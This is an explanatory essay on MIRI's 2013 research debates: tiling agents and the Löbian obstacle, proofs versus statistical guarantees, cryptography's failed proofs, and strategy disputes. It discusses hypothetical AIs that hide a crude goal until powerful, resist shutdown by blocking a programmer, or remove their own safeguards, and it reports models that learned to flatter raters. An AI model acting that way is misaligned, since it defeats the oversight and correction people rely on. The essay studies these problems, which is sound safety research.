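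In the transcript that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky went through several kinds of part and answered that it depended on what each could change. He said an error in the code that controls self-modification could permanently alter the AI's purpose, while an error in its eyesight probably wouldn't.

| Part of the AI | Yudkowsky's opinion |
|---|---|
| A program that suggests proofs for a checker to verify | Its workings don't matter, unless it is a hostile superintelligence that can break out. |
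| A vision system with learned settings but a well-understood learning method | He was basically happy to include it. |
| A vision system made of evolving programs that nobody understands | He was much more nervous. |
| Learned rules for acting in the outside world | He was a little nervous, but thought them fine at 2013 levels of power. |
| Learned rules for rewriting the AI itself | People might get something useful out of them after another 50 years of research. |

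He thought designers could put opaque parts into an architecture they had planned for safety, but he was much more pessimistic about adding such an architecture to a finished AI.

Developers have since done roughly what he was gloomy about. In a modern AI agent, one trained network both interprets inputs and chooses actions, so no separate, readable component holds the goals. Developers add safety training and monitoring to that network. They also use such networks to help write and train the next ones, which is close to the last row of the table. Proofs about a small, readable core don't apply to these systems because they don't have one.

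### Small risks and a billion rewrites

Yudkowsky agreed with part of Steinhardt's complaint about logic. First-order logic, the standard formal language for mathematical proofs, describes the outside world badly because the world is uncertain and its categories are blurred. It describes a computer chip much better, since engineers design transistors to be either on or off. He therefore wanted proofs about the AI's reasoning, which happens on the chip, rather than about the world.

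An AI might prove that its next version will still revise its beliefs correctly when it gets new evidence about a bridge, even though it can't prove that the bridge will stand. Yudkowsky admitted that perfectly correct revision takes too much computation, so the proof would have to be about an approximation, and he thought even that was probably out of reach. He hoped instead for a proof that the AI could expect its reasoning to improve, without each rewrite adding a separate chance of error.

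The separate chances mattered because he imagined an AI going through a billion rewrites. To keep the total risk down to 1%, each rewrite could carry a risk of only about 1 in 100 billion. Confirming that figure with 95% confidence from tests alone would require about 300 billion independent tests of each rewrite, with no failures.

If an AI's axioms are true, then everything it correctly proves from them is true, so a proof of 10,000 steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false, the AI takes that risk once, however many times it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky cared more about this property than about using logic. He suggested that even if the real solution didn't use theorems, it might resemble logic.

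He had used the same argument earlier in 2013 against people who wanted less perfect safety. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Kaj Sotala and a co-author preferred a 40% chance of something 40% safe to a 10% chance of complete safety. On those figures, the modest plan has a 16% chance of a good outcome and the ambitious one 10%. They added that an AGI based on a perfect theory would need shortcuts and compromises to run on real machines, so the finished program wouldn't be provably friendly either.

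Yudkowsky replied that the 40% was an illusion. He argued that people who settled for rough safety would never examine a design closely enough to notice that its risks added up to near-certain disaster. He had seen many ideas whose inventors gave them perhaps a 40% chance of working, and he thought none of them had any chance.

The argument holds only if the risk stays roughly level from one rewrite to the next. One commenter on the tiling announcement pointed out that if the chances of disaster were 1%, then 0.1%, then 0.01% and so on, they would add up to only about 1.1%. Another asked why they would fall so fast. They might if each version of the AI were better than the last at spotting mistakes, but an AI whose goals had already shifted slightly might not count the shift as a mistake.

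Steinhardt offered a different way to stop the risks adding up. He had used a statistical tool called a supermartingale in his own research on verification, and he thought it might apply here. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. It could work like this for an AI:

1. Give the AI a risk score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that a catastrophe has happened and can't be undone.
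2. Allow a rewrite only if the expected score afterwards is no higher than the score now.
3. If the score starts at 0.05, its average over all possible futures then stays at or below 0.05, however many rewrites follow.
4. A catastrophe counts as 1 in that average and nothing counts as less than 0, so the chance of catastrophe can never exceed 5%.

An AI could take some risks under this rule if it balanced them against each other. Steinhardt suggested that it might accept a danger now to get information that would reduce later dangers.

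Fallenstein, who worked out a version of this argument in the thread, thought it mostly restated the problem, because everyone wanted the risks not to accumulate and the mathematics provided no way to bring that about. Steinhardt answered that restating a problem can suggest new ways to attack it. Yudkowsky couldn't see where the first reliable estimates of risk would come from, because he thought any change in the AI's circumstances would invalidate earlier statistics.

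Steinhardt had shown that proof isn't the only way to keep risks from accumulating. But his method works only if someone defines a score that actually measures the danger and the AI correctly predicts that score for successors more capable than itself. The proof method has the same two gaps, in the definition of safety and in the AI's trust in its successors.

### The AI that made people smile

At the October meeting, Steinhardt said that Yudkowsky didn't seem to trust any statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky replied, "I trust statistical guarantees to do what the guarantee actually says." After 1,000 good draws from the same barrel, he was happy to put the chance that the next draw would be bad below 1 in 1,000. (A standard rule gives 1 in 1,002.) But a guarantee like this doesn't cover an AI that has become superintelligent, because that AI is not another draw from the same barrel.

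His example was an AI that had reliably made people happy in 10,000 trials. Its programmers knew only how it had behaved, not what its goal was. While the AI was weak, it could get people to smile only by making them happy, so the very different goals of making people smile and making them happy led to the same behaviour.

| The AI's real goal | What it does while weak | What it does once powerful |
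|---|---|---|
| Human happiness | Makes people happy | Makes people happy |
| As many smiles as possible | Makes people happy | Covers everything with smiling faces |

More trials of the weak AI wouldn't have helped. Suppose the programmers initially gave the second goal a 10% chance. The AI would succeed in every trial under either goal, so after 10,000 successes the programmers should still give the second goal a 10% chance. To tell the goals apart, they would need to look inside the AI or test it in a situation where the goals lead to different actions, and such a test might be fatal.

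Steinhardt and Amodei thought the example described an extraordinarily badly made AI. It must have learned a great deal about what pleases people to make them smile, yet its goal was so crude that a drawing of a face could satisfy it. Amodei called its model of the world "very brittle". Yudkowsky answered that the AI's model of the world was fine and that the programmers had misunderstood. In his view, the AI understood the difference between a smile and happiness, and it achieved its goal both before and after the change.

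Steinhardt then argued that the world changes all the time, not just after an AI becomes superintelligent. Websites change their addresses, for instance, and an AI that couldn't cope with such changes would break down long before it became dangerous. He also pointed to the human brain, which keeps working after losing a part. Humans can't edit their own code, however, and Yudkowsky thought their brains were robust mainly against the kinds of problems they had evolved with. As an example of a problem they hadn't evolved with, he mentioned what high-fructose corn syrup does to people.

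Amodei made the related suggestion that perhaps most AIs that could have ended the world would first make some blunder that stopped them from working at all, so safety and competence would tend to go together. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but held that an unsafe AI could still work.

His reason was that an AI can detect errors in its beliefs in a way that it can't detect errors in its goals. If it comes to believe that things fall upwards, its predictions fail ("reality bites back", as he put it), and the healthy parts of the system can detect the error. If a fault changes a tenth of its goals, no prediction fails, so the other nine-tenths have no way to detect the fault.

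This is a good answer to the claim that a competent AI will automatically have sensible goals, but a weaker one to Steinhardt's point about robustness, because developers can test an AI's goals in many situations before it becomes powerful. An AI that wanted smiles might reveal this early, for example by preferring to tell jokes to someone who needed a doctor. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the AI meeting some important situation only after it is too powerful to correct.

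People at the meeting also discussed whether an AI could learn the right goals. Steinhardt described programs that inferred what a driver wanted, such as smooth roads with good grip, by watching them drive. Yudkowsky noted that the programmers had already sorted the roads into types. He said he would be more impressed by an AI that had no prior information about video games but could watch someone play *Super Mario Bros.* and conclude that the player wanted to survive.

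Steinhardt expected a capable AI to form concepts of the things people care about, if only to predict what people would do, though it wouldn't necessarily act on those concepts. Yudkowsky thought it would learn the wrong concept, because a concept that predicts what people approve of has to cover everything that wins their approval, including tricks that fool them. Karnofsky asked whether there was really no natural difference between what makes people cheer and what a reasonable person would call flourishing. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would have no practical reason to work out what such a person would call flourishing unless it already cared about it.

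Modern AI systems can easily explain what a *Super Mario* player wants and discuss the difference between happiness and smiling, so Steinhardt was right about concepts. But some language models trained on people's ratings of their answers learned to flatter the raters. This is a mild version of what Yudkowsky described, since flattery wins approval without doing the user much good. Developers noticed it because the models were not powerful enough to hide it or do anything much worse.

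### Software for a safety-critical machine

Muehlhauser compared a Friendly AI to a robot on its way to Mars. Engineers test some of the robot's parts statistically, prove certain properties of others and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays damage a component. He wanted to use every available method on an AI too, and thought an AI would need much more of this work than a spacecraft.

Steinhardt disliked the comparison because a Mars rover's very restricted surroundings make its designers' job easier. "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff", he said. A general AI would be far more complicated than a rover, and Amodei summed up the disagreement as whether people should respond to that complexity by trying harder to get formal guarantees or by moving away from them and thinking more statistically.

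Yudkowsky said that a working Friendly AI might well have something like a 99.99999% chance of success. He didn't think anyone could build a complicated system, test its parts and calculate a 90% chance that the whole would work. If they understood it well enough to justify 90%, he argued, they could add a few more nines with a little more effort.

This doesn't follow in general. Insurers can often say that about one house in several hundred will burn this year without being able to reduce the risk to one in ten million. Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible for software, where an engineer who can trace a fault to its cause can often remove it. But it assumes that people will understand an AI as well as they do an ordinary program, which Steinhardt and Amodei doubted.

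### Could an AI check its successor directly?

Steinhardt returned to the subject in a Less Wrong discussion of Muehlhauser's late 2013 post *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. He thought MIRI had gone wrong by not considering concrete examples. Computer scientists regularly prove useful facts about programs, even though no method can do so for every program. People also predict their own future behaviour without running into Löb's theorem, and he asked why an AI would have more trouble.

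He sketched a method that avoids the theorem. An AI that wants to replace part of its code could divide the possible states of the world into a limited number of groups. For each group, it would then list every group that might come next under the new code, including any it was unsure about. The dam's computer, for example, might be considering a new program for the gates.

| Water level now | What the new program does | Possible levels an hour later |
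|---|---|---|
| Low | Shuts the gates | Low or medium |
| Medium | Opens the gates halfway | Low, medium or high |
| High | Opens the gates fully | Medium or high |

No row leads to an overflow, so if the table is right, the dam will never overflow. The computer has proved this by examining what the new program does, without having to trust the new program's own proofs. Steinhardt accepted that some safe programs would fail this kind of check. He didn't think this mattered much, because the AI could choose to write successors that were easy to check.

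Fallenstein answered that MIRI was worried about programs that will write further programs, not about safe programs that happen to be hard to check. The first AI in a line can't draw up a table for the millionth, because a far more intelligent machine will design the millionth using principles that the first AI doesn't know. All the first AI can do is argue that each AI in the line will build only what it has proved safe. That argument relies on trusting a successor's proofs, and the Löbian obstacle blocks it.

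To explain why human-style reasoning wouldn't be enough, Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt that tried to make itself superintelligent through billions of small changes, checking each one with careful but ordinary thought. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would end up with different values or stop working, unless it realised that it couldn't be confident enough and gave up on most of the changes.

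Steinhardt thought that because people can reason successfully about themselves, there is probably a similar method that is less strict than proof but safe enough for an AI to use on itself. Fallenstein had guessed that this was his underlying view, and Steinhardt agreed. Christiano took a position between them. He thought Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of Christiano's own result on probabilistic logic. But he also thought it was worth understanding reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", which nobody had formalized, even if people managed without a formal account.

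Steinhardt kept asking for a realistic case in which the obstacle would cause trouble. Fallenstein could describe simplified AIs that ran into it, but couldn't write down a real self-rewriting AGI that did, because nobody could write down a real AGI of any kind. The answer was fair, but it didn't resolve Steinhardt's complaint. MIRI had proved that a certain kind of reasoner gets stuck, but had only an informal argument that a real AI would need to reason that way.

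Later research has moved in Steinhardt's direction. In *Seeking collaborators*, one tiling researcher wrote of having "lost interest in the Löbian approach" because results based on probability looked strong enough and their solutions less suspicious. Demski and colleagues replaced proofs with expected utility, but they still start from the concern about successors that MIRI first studied with proof-based agents. They argue that designing a safe AI isn't enough if the AI may later want to remove its own safeguards, either by rewriting itself or by manipulating people.

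### Proofs that fail

An AI might also act on a faulty proof, or its designers might prove the wrong thing. Wei Dai had raised this before the meeting, in the Less Wrong comment that Karnofsky quoted in his 2012 essay. Dai feared that people would prove a design safe and then discover a mistake in the proof or in their formal definition of safety. He said this happened a lot in cryptography, even after decades of work on how to write such proofs. He had some experience in the field. A review of its failures that he recommended cited an attack he had found on SSH2, a protocol for secure remote login.

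A reader objected that proofs that ordinary algorithms are correct seem to fail less often than security proofs. Dai suggested two reasons. People can test algorithms and throw out the bad ones before anyone tries to prove them correct. A correct answer is also easier to define than security against an opponent who may try anything. He thought Friendliness was worse than security on both counts, and that researchers wouldn't have decades to learn from their mistakes.

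MIRI agreed with much of this. Its *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) appeared three weeks before the October meeting and took its main examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption system and proved that anyone who could read its messages could also factor a very large number. People called the system provably secure because nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers, but nobody has proved that a fast way doesn't exist.

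Soon afterwards, Ron Rivest noticed that Rabin's definition of security also left out attackers who might trick the system's owner into decrypting a message of their choice. A small example shows how much damage this does. In Rabin's system, the sender squares the message and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*. Suppose *n* is 77, and the attacker doesn't know its factors.

1. The attacker picks the number 10 and squares it to get 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.
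2. The attacker gets the owner to decrypt 23.
3. Four different numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23, and one of them is 45. Suppose the owner's system returns 45.
4. The attacker subtracts 10 from 45 to get 35, and finds that the largest number dividing both 35 and 77 is 7.
5. Since 77 is 7 × 11, the attacker has factored *n* and can now read every message.

The trick works about half the time, and the attacker can repeat it with other numbers. Rabin's proof was correct, but it covered only attackers who work without the owner's help. The attack follows from the proof, because if anyone who can decrypt can also factor, then an attacker who can get the owner to decrypt for them can factor too.

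Other attackers have used information that the proofs didn't mention, such as error messages or how much electricity a computer consumes while it decrypts. Some of the proofs were wrong. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and co-authors published a new kind of digital signature with a four-page proof of security. Two years later, other researchers showed that it was easy to break and traced the failure to an error in the proof.

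MIRI drew the same conclusion about AI. Nobody can be completely certain that a formal definition of friendliness includes everything people care about, or that a long proof has no mistakes. The definition is likely to be much harder to get right than a definition of security, since it involves a lot of philosophy. MIRI's staff therefore tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly". The post at first reported finding no example of Yudkowsky using it, but a reader later pointed out several similar phrases in his writing, including "provably correct Friendly AI" in 2008.

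MIRI still thought proofs were a worthwhile addition to testing. It didn't expect anyone to verify a whole AGI, and suggested that designers might prove things only about a top layer that controlled the rest. In the post's summary, MIRI's message was that a design proved correct might work, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work."

The examples support the first half of that message much better than the second. They show that proofs can fail and that people can sometimes gain confidence from them anyway, but not that an unproved AI must fail. To support that last claim, MIRI needed the argument about a billion rewrites, which assumes that only proof can stop the risks from adding up.

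Cryptographers disagreed about how much to conclude from such failures. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, whose criticisms MIRI's post cited, had argued that proving theorems was often of limited relevance to cryptography. Goldreich's *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) called their claims "utterly wrong". Cryptography Engineering's *In defense of Provable Security* (2013) acknowledged that some old systems with proofs were as broken as those without, because their designers had chosen keys that were too small. The post also discussed a critic's view that proofs can't replace human experts who try to break a system.

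That last point is awkward for Friendly AI. Cryptographers can publish a system, invite attacks and replace it when one succeeds. A cryptography research assistant who commented on Sotala's post had seen a theorem from a major journal turn out to be false when a student tried to implement it, and the student lost some time. If people discover a flaw in a safety proof by running a superintelligent AI, they may not have a chance to correct it.

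Gwern argues in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that the error rate of proofs limits how confident anyone should be in conclusions that rest on them. If 1 in 100 proofs of a certain kind contains a fatal mistake, someone who relies on such a proof shouldn't be more than about 99% sure of the result, even if the theorem puts the chance of failure at one in a trillion. A billion rewrites that all depend on the same proof share that 1% risk instead of each adding a separate one.

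### What mathematicians said

Few mathematicians or logicians seem to have recorded a judgement of MIRI's work at the time. Most of the technical criticism under the tiling announcement came from Steinhardt, who described himself as a statistician. He doubted that an AI would need to prove its rewrites safe, or that it could. He also thought MIRI separated self-modification too sharply from learning, since any program that learns is already changing itself. But he wasn't very confident in these views, and he thought it reasonable for MIRI to continue while other researchers followed other hunches.

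Steinhardt also believed that the builders of any AI, friendly or not, would have to solve most of the problems MIRI was working on. Another contributor thought this quite likely, and was more confident that MIRI's results would be either necessary for every kind of AI or useless for all of them. Even then, people might benefit from understanding the ideas before anyone could build the machines. Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who had been involved with GiveWell, mainly doubted that anyone could yet know which model of AI to study.

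Yudkowsky wanted an outside opinion and suggested asking Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at MIT. Muehlhauser had already corresponded with him. Aaronson thought AI was probably centuries away, which made it very hard to know what would help. Muehlhauser asked whether he would say the same if AI might arrive much sooner. Aaronson answered that his views about the most pressing tasks "would almost certainly be different" if he gave any significant weight to AI within a few decades.

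AI has since advanced far faster than Aaronson expected, so his stated reason for doubt no longer holds. But he was judging whether early work on AI safety could be useful. He gave no opinion on whether proof-based agents were a good model, and he didn't say that he would have chosen to work on Löb's theorem without that doubt.

In the discussion with Steinhardt, a commenter who worked on the theory of programming languages wrote that theoretical limits on what people can prove about programs do cause real difficulties, and that specialists cope by designing languages in which the worst cases can't arise. This gives some support both to Steinhardt's view that researchers can usually get round such limits and to MIRI's view that doing so takes deliberate work.

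Logicians and computer scientists later gave more formal opinions. In Open Philanthropy's *Consolidated public reviews*, one reviewer considered a MIRI paper about a proof-checking system that could reason about itself. The reviewer called the general topic "venerable", since Alan Turing had worked on it, but found it less common for researchers to take an engineering approach and build a system that can check real theorems automatically. The paper came with a working prototype. This is a favourable opinion of the paper's place in logic, but it doesn't settle whether the work would make an AI safer.

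### When machines check the proofs

Some of the old objections to proofs were that long ones took people years to write and that human readers missed mistakes in them. A proof assistant deals with such mistakes by checking every step by computer, but the author has to spell out even the trivial steps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that mathematicians had expected to spend years converting the theorem's proof into a form that the proof assistant Lean could check.

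AI agents have made formalizing proofs much faster. On 26 October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof took about 100 mathematicians and filled roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which finished the work in 24 days and produced about 43 million lines of code. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project found a problem in one published argument and had to use a different route.

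An error like the one in Boldyreva's four pages would now be much less likely to survive, and people can no longer dismiss a safety proof just because it would be too long for them to write or check. Yudkowsky had hoped for something like this. In a 2005 message quoted in MIRI's post, he imagined an AI that could produce and verify proofs about its own rewrites at least as well as a human mathematician.

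Dai's other worry remains, because a proof assistant can't check whether the definitions mean what people intended. Mathematicians agreed long ago on the definitions for finite simple groups, but people haven't agreed on what it means for an AI to be safe. A computer could correctly check a proof that the AI in Yudkowsky's example would keep its goal of producing smiles through a billion rewrites, but the proof wouldn't show that this was the right goal.

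A participant in a later Less Wrong discussion, *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, explained why the definition is hard to write. It may be feasible to prove that attackers can't stop a program from doing its job, but to prove that the program is no threat to anything else, someone has to list all the ways its actions could do harm. Even a complete list of forbidden actions wouldn't be enough, because some attacks on databases consist entirely of ordinary commands that are each harmless by themselves.

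Some researchers think this is achievable with better tools. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls it too pessimistic to treat AI systems as black boxes. It proposes working out what a trained network has learned and converting it into a formal description that researchers can prove things about. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a document for the British research funding agency ARIA, Dalrymple (2023) suggested combining mathematical proofs with scientific models of the world. ARIA moved this work into a broader programme in August 2026.

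These plans are more ambitious than Yudkowsky's 2013 plan. He wanted to prove things only about an AI's reasoning, because he thought logic described the outside world badly. Proving that an AI won't harm people also requires describing the people and their surroundings. The proof is then only as good as that description, just as Rabin's proof depended on his description of an attacker.

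## Why did MIRI choose problems that a real AI might never meet?

Late in the October 2013 meeting, Steinhardt suggested that any design for a safe AI might have to overcome the Löbian obstacle, which stops an AI that acts only on proofs from approving a successor like itself. Yudkowsky said this was not so, and Steinhardt replied that he then didn't know why Yudkowsky cared about it. In the transcript that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky answered, "Because it was a problem crisp enough that other people can work on."

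He thought a real AI might well use methods in which the obstacle never arose, or that somebody might find a very simple way round it. But the obstacle was a clear example of something people didn't know how to do when they tried to formalise a system's reasoning about itself. He had found it extremely hard to split off any part of Friendly AI that other people could work on, so he greatly valued a problem they could start on.

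Steinhardt had heard Yudkowsky say several times that the obstacle wasn't a big one. He thought Yudkowsky meant that it was a small obstacle MIRI expected to overcome easily, not that it might be no obstacle at all. He had also only skimmed the draft on tiling agents, where Yudkowsky gave an example of a possible way around it. Steinhardt later added a note to the transcript saying that some of his remarks about the obstacle were attempts to understand Yudkowsky, not his own beliefs. After they cleared up the misunderstanding, he found that he agreed with Yudkowsky more than he had thought.

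If a critic who had often talked to Yudkowsky could misread him on this, other people probably did too. MIRI was partly to blame. In its strategy post for 2013, it used the obstacle as its example of a mathematical problem in Friendly AI but didn't mention that a real AI might never face it.

### Does a tractable problem teach anything?

Steinhardt suggested that Yudkowsky might be wrong about which questions mattered for Friendly AI. Yudkowsky replied by discussing several ways he could be wrong.

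| What might turn out to be true | Yudkowsky's reaction |
|---|---|
| The Löbian obstacle is irrelevant. | This was probable from the start. |
| Work on the obstacle taught people nothing about how self-reasoning works. | This would be sad, but it was plausible. |
| Self-modification is the wrong way to approach AI. | This was much less probable, but still possible. |
| A rapid increase in AI's intelligence is the wrong thing to worry about. | He would be astonished. |

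So Yudkowsky's defence depended on the second row. He was betting that people who worked on an obstacle they might never meet would learn something about self-reasoning that they could use elsewhere.

The danger is that researchers choose a problem because it is easier to study, even if solving it won't help make real AI safe. A simplified problem is a good guide only if its difficulty remains when the model becomes more realistic. Soares and Fallenstein offered some evidence that this one's does. Many of the same difficulties had turned up in early attempts to replace proof with probability, although they granted that the obstacle might look like an artefact of formal logic, since practical AI systems would have to reason with uncertainty.

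Later researchers got further by using probability, and some of them lost interest in the obstacle but kept studying how an agent can trust its successor. People had started working on self-reasoning because of the obstacle, as Yudkowsky wanted. But they were still studying ideal agents, and nobody has shown that what they learned applies to trained neural networks.

Finding crisp problems also took a lot of work. Yudkowsky guessed that stating the Löbian obstacle was about half the work of solving it. He and Herreshoff had spent time on it partly to make sure it had no easy solution. Amodei thought this was unnecessary. He said that if MIRI explained in ordinary English what the problem was and why people should care, they were smart enough to do the rest. Yudkowsky doubted it and pointed out that even testing the idea would take resources. Steinhardt expected Yudkowsky's approach to attract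 more people, because a researcher given a problem that is already 70% or 80% solved can get a paper out of it with little extra work.

MIRI's choice of problems therefore depended heavily on which ones somebody had managed to state precisely. Yudkowsky said he had no good equivalent of the Löbian obstacle in other parts of Friendly AI. He could list other things that nobody knew how to do even with infinite computing power, but they were less precisely defined.

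### Why MIRI turned to mathematics in 2013

Yudkowsky's main reason for technical research was that nobody else was doing it. At the October meeting, Muehlhauser said he had moved from strategy to technical work at the beginning of the year partly because no one else would make the technical progress. He also thought technical problems attracted more intelligent people than strategy did. He hoped these people would then think about strategy too, and was inviting workshop participants to a reading group on a draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

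Other groups had meanwhile taken over much of MIRI's earlier work. The Center for Applied Rationality ran the training in clear thinking, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was doing more outreach, with prestige that MIRI couldn't match.

In its strategy post, MIRI also argued that academics would engage more readily with math problems than with research on AI strategy, which is speculative, crosses several disciplines and relies on assumptions that many people reject. A mathematician can understand a precisely stated problem quickly, and may enjoy it without believing that AI is dangerous. When MIRI posted a draft result online, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers and several other mathematicians commented on it within hours. Most of the workshops MIRI planned were also cheap, at about $5,000 each.

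The post divided the open problems into mathematical ones and philosophical ones, such as how to work out what people would want if they knew more. Nobody could yet state the philosophical ones clearly. MIRI hoped to turn them into mathematics, as Kolmogorov had done with complexity and Shannon with information. It put the mathematical ones first because good philosophical research was hard to buy and impressed academics less than mathematical research did.

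Most of these reasons explain why mathematics was easier to organise, and they would apply about equally well to a mathematical problem with no bearing on AI. Only a few concern what the work would achieve. One is that Muehlhauser expected people to learn some facts about strategy only by trying to build a safe AI. For example, he wanted to know how close the design of a Friendly AI would be to designs worse than an indifferent one. An indifferent AI might kill everyone in pursuit of some pointless goal, but an AI with almost the right values might keep people alive and make them suffer.

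By the end of the year, there was some mixed evidence about the academic argument. MIRI received 227 serious applications for its workshops between June and December, and judged 60 applicants promising. But in his review of the year, Muehlhauser wrote that the workshops had led to less independent work on Friendly AI than he had hoped. People who treated the problems as interesting mathematics could spend all day on questions that looked close to the important ones but had no apparent value for Friendly AI. Those who made the most progress had Friendly AI in mind. This weakened the idea that mathematicians could help without caring about the purpose of the work.

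### Wei Dai's objection that MIRI neglected strategy

Wei Dai argued with Muehlhauser about these priorities on Less Wrong in 2013. Dai already feared that work on Friendly AI would speed up dangerous AI. He complained that MIRI was making a big push to popularise this work while doing almost nothing to interest people in strategy, which seemed to have no such drawback. He suggested holding workshops on strategy or posting more about it on Less Wrong.

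Muehlhauser answered that "almost nothing" was wrong. MIRI had paid Carl Shulman for years to do mostly strategic research, and most of its publications were about strategy. But Muehlhauser thought new strategic insights were hard to find, because a few people had found most of the easy ones in the previous 15 years and written few of them down.

Dai thought it was crazy for the world to depend on what was in two or three people's heads. Muehlhauser agreed, and had tried many ways of getting Yudkowsky and Shulman to write faster, including paying other people to interview them. But Dai concluded that if the experts weren't going to publish, outsiders should do their own research in the open, even if they repeated much of what the experts knew. MIRI was discouraging them by saying they had a lot of catching up to do.

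He also asked what MIRI had learned about strategy from its mathematical workshops. "Very little so far", Muehlhauser replied, adding that the workshops hadn't been going for long. He hoped to find out how hard the mathematics and philosophy were, how much of the work outsiders could do and which problems were too dangerous to discuss in public.

Dai thought getting the information this way had very large downsides. The workshops might attract people who cared only about the technical puzzles, and their papers would attract more such people. If MIRI later decided that the work was too dangerous, he asked, how would it get everyone to stop? Muehlhauser didn't answer in the thread, but suggested that they discuss it in person with Yudkowsky.

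Another contributor, who was working on the probabilistic logic, agreed with Dai that strategy was probably more important than the mathematics, but still favoured the mathematics because concrete results would make concern about AI safety more credible. That is a reasonable argument for producing good mathematics, but not for choosing Löb's theorem over any other respectable problem connected with AI.

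### Whom should MIRI recruit?

Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians were the right people for the work. He thought that looking for the most intelligent people was too simple an approach, because different problems need different skills. Of the 35 researchers who attended MIRI's workshops in 2013, 15 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Almost all were under 30, and only three were assistant professors or above.

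Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with people like Steinhardt who worked on AI. He thought Friendly AI was too hard for a small team that Yudkowsky had trained himself, and that the work needed to become a large academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would find this more attractive if he could see a way for everyone to learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody building an unsafe one five years earlier.

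Yudkowsky also doubted that most academics would be good at the work. Computer security experts try to break a system as soon as they invent it, but he had seen people invent theories of Friendly AI and never ask how they could fail. Karnofsky thought these people didn't take the subject seriously. Once good researchers decided it mattered, he said, they would criticise their own ideas as they did in any other field. Amodei pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument was circular, because his examples of a rare skill all came from Friendly AI, and the others at the meeting were disputing whether that deserved to be a field.

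Steinhardt added that MIRI shouldn't judge newcomers by their first proposals, at least for their first 100 hours or so. He said that would be as unfair as judging Yudkowsky by how well he could implement a machine-learning algorithm.

Much of this puzzled Muehlhauser, because he saw bringing academics into the subject as a large part of his job. He thought their real disagreement was about which academics to approach and how much of the work to do in public. That dispute was closely tied to the choice of problems, because logicians could start on the Löbian obstacle at once, while people who trained neural networks could do very little with it.

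### Steinhardt's alternatives

Steinhardt was much more excited about the problem of how an AI could learn what people want. In a version he had heard from Christiano, an AI with unlimited computing power has to find out which goals it is supposed to pursue. Yudkowsky proposed a variant in which the AI has to learn the goals from human brains without gaining a reason to rewrite those brains. He thought this might be too easy, but could be worth writing up anyway in case his own solution was wrong.

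Steinhardt therefore had no objection to imagining unlimited computing power. His complaint was about which problem MIRI used it on.

In January 2014, Steinhardt was blunter in a conversation with Muehlhauser, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. He said he didn't know how to convince AI researchers that decision theory was relevant, because he didn't think it was likely to be. Muehlhauser was unsure himself. He thought program synthesis, in which computers write programs to meet a given specification, might be more useful, and Steinhardt shared this intuition.

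Steinhardt recommended working on specification. Researchers were already fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement, but much worse at writing requirements that match what people intuitively want. He also mentioned tools for understanding how an AI makes its predictions. He wanted researchers to treat AI safety as a series of increasingly difficult problems, starting with the AI systems of the time, instead of trying to guess what an AGI would look like in the abstract.

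Muehlhauser acknowledged that work on the easy problems might be quite different from what the hard ones needed, and he expected this to be common. Engineers can test a self-driving car, switch it off, adjust it and retest it, but they may not be able to do this with an AGI that is improving itself. Still, Muehlhauser thought that a future AI might have a small, formally verified core surrounded by unverified parts. As a model, he mentioned seL4, a verified operating system kernel.

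Steinhardt's approach has an advantage even if the last problems in the series are different, because researchers can see whether a method works on a real system before relying on it for a more powerful one. With the Löbian obstacle, researchers could tell clearly whether they had solved the mathematical problem, but solving it would not show whether it mattered for a real AI.

### The shutdown button

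The second problem Yudkowsky presented to the October meeting was how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. Suppose an AI's goal is to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks. It can see a programmer reaching for its shutdown button, and it has a free robotic hand that it could use to stop them.

Steinhardt first suggested a program that checks an input about every thousand instructions and stops if it reads a 1. Yudkowsky objected that this off switch was part of the machine but not of the AI's goals, so the AI would build another machine without the switch as soon as it could.

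The problem is harder than it looks. Suppose, for example, the AI will stack 100 blocks if it keeps running and 10 if somebody shuts it down now. Its designers could offer it a bonus for being shut down.

| Bonus for shutdown | Value to the AI of being shut down | Value of carrying on | What the AI has reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | Block the programmer's hand |
| 200 | 210 | 100 | Press the button itself |
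| 90 | 100 | 100 | Neither |

Stuart Armstrong's method, utility indifference, aims for the last row. But an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks, or to build one into its successor. Soares and Fallenstein described the method as only a partial solution.

Steinhardt accepted that the problem mattered but wouldn't have chosen to work on it yet. He thought researchers first needed a sensible way to describe an AI that is part of its surroundings. Yudkowsky agreed that breaking a big problem into smaller ones was the right method, and said this was how he had arrived at the shutdown button.

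The shutdown problem is a better argument for MIRI's approach than the Löbian obstacle. It is nearly as easy to state, and it doesn't depend on the AI acting on proofs. It applies to any AI that can plan, has a goal and understands that it can't achieve the goal if somebody switches it off.

### Solving problems with unlimited computing power

MIRI also had a general argument for studying agents that nobody could build. If people couldn't say how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, they probably weren't ready to solve it with a real computer. Soares and Fallenstein made this argument in the December 2014 agenda, and a later essay, *MIRI's Approach*, gave the fullest version.

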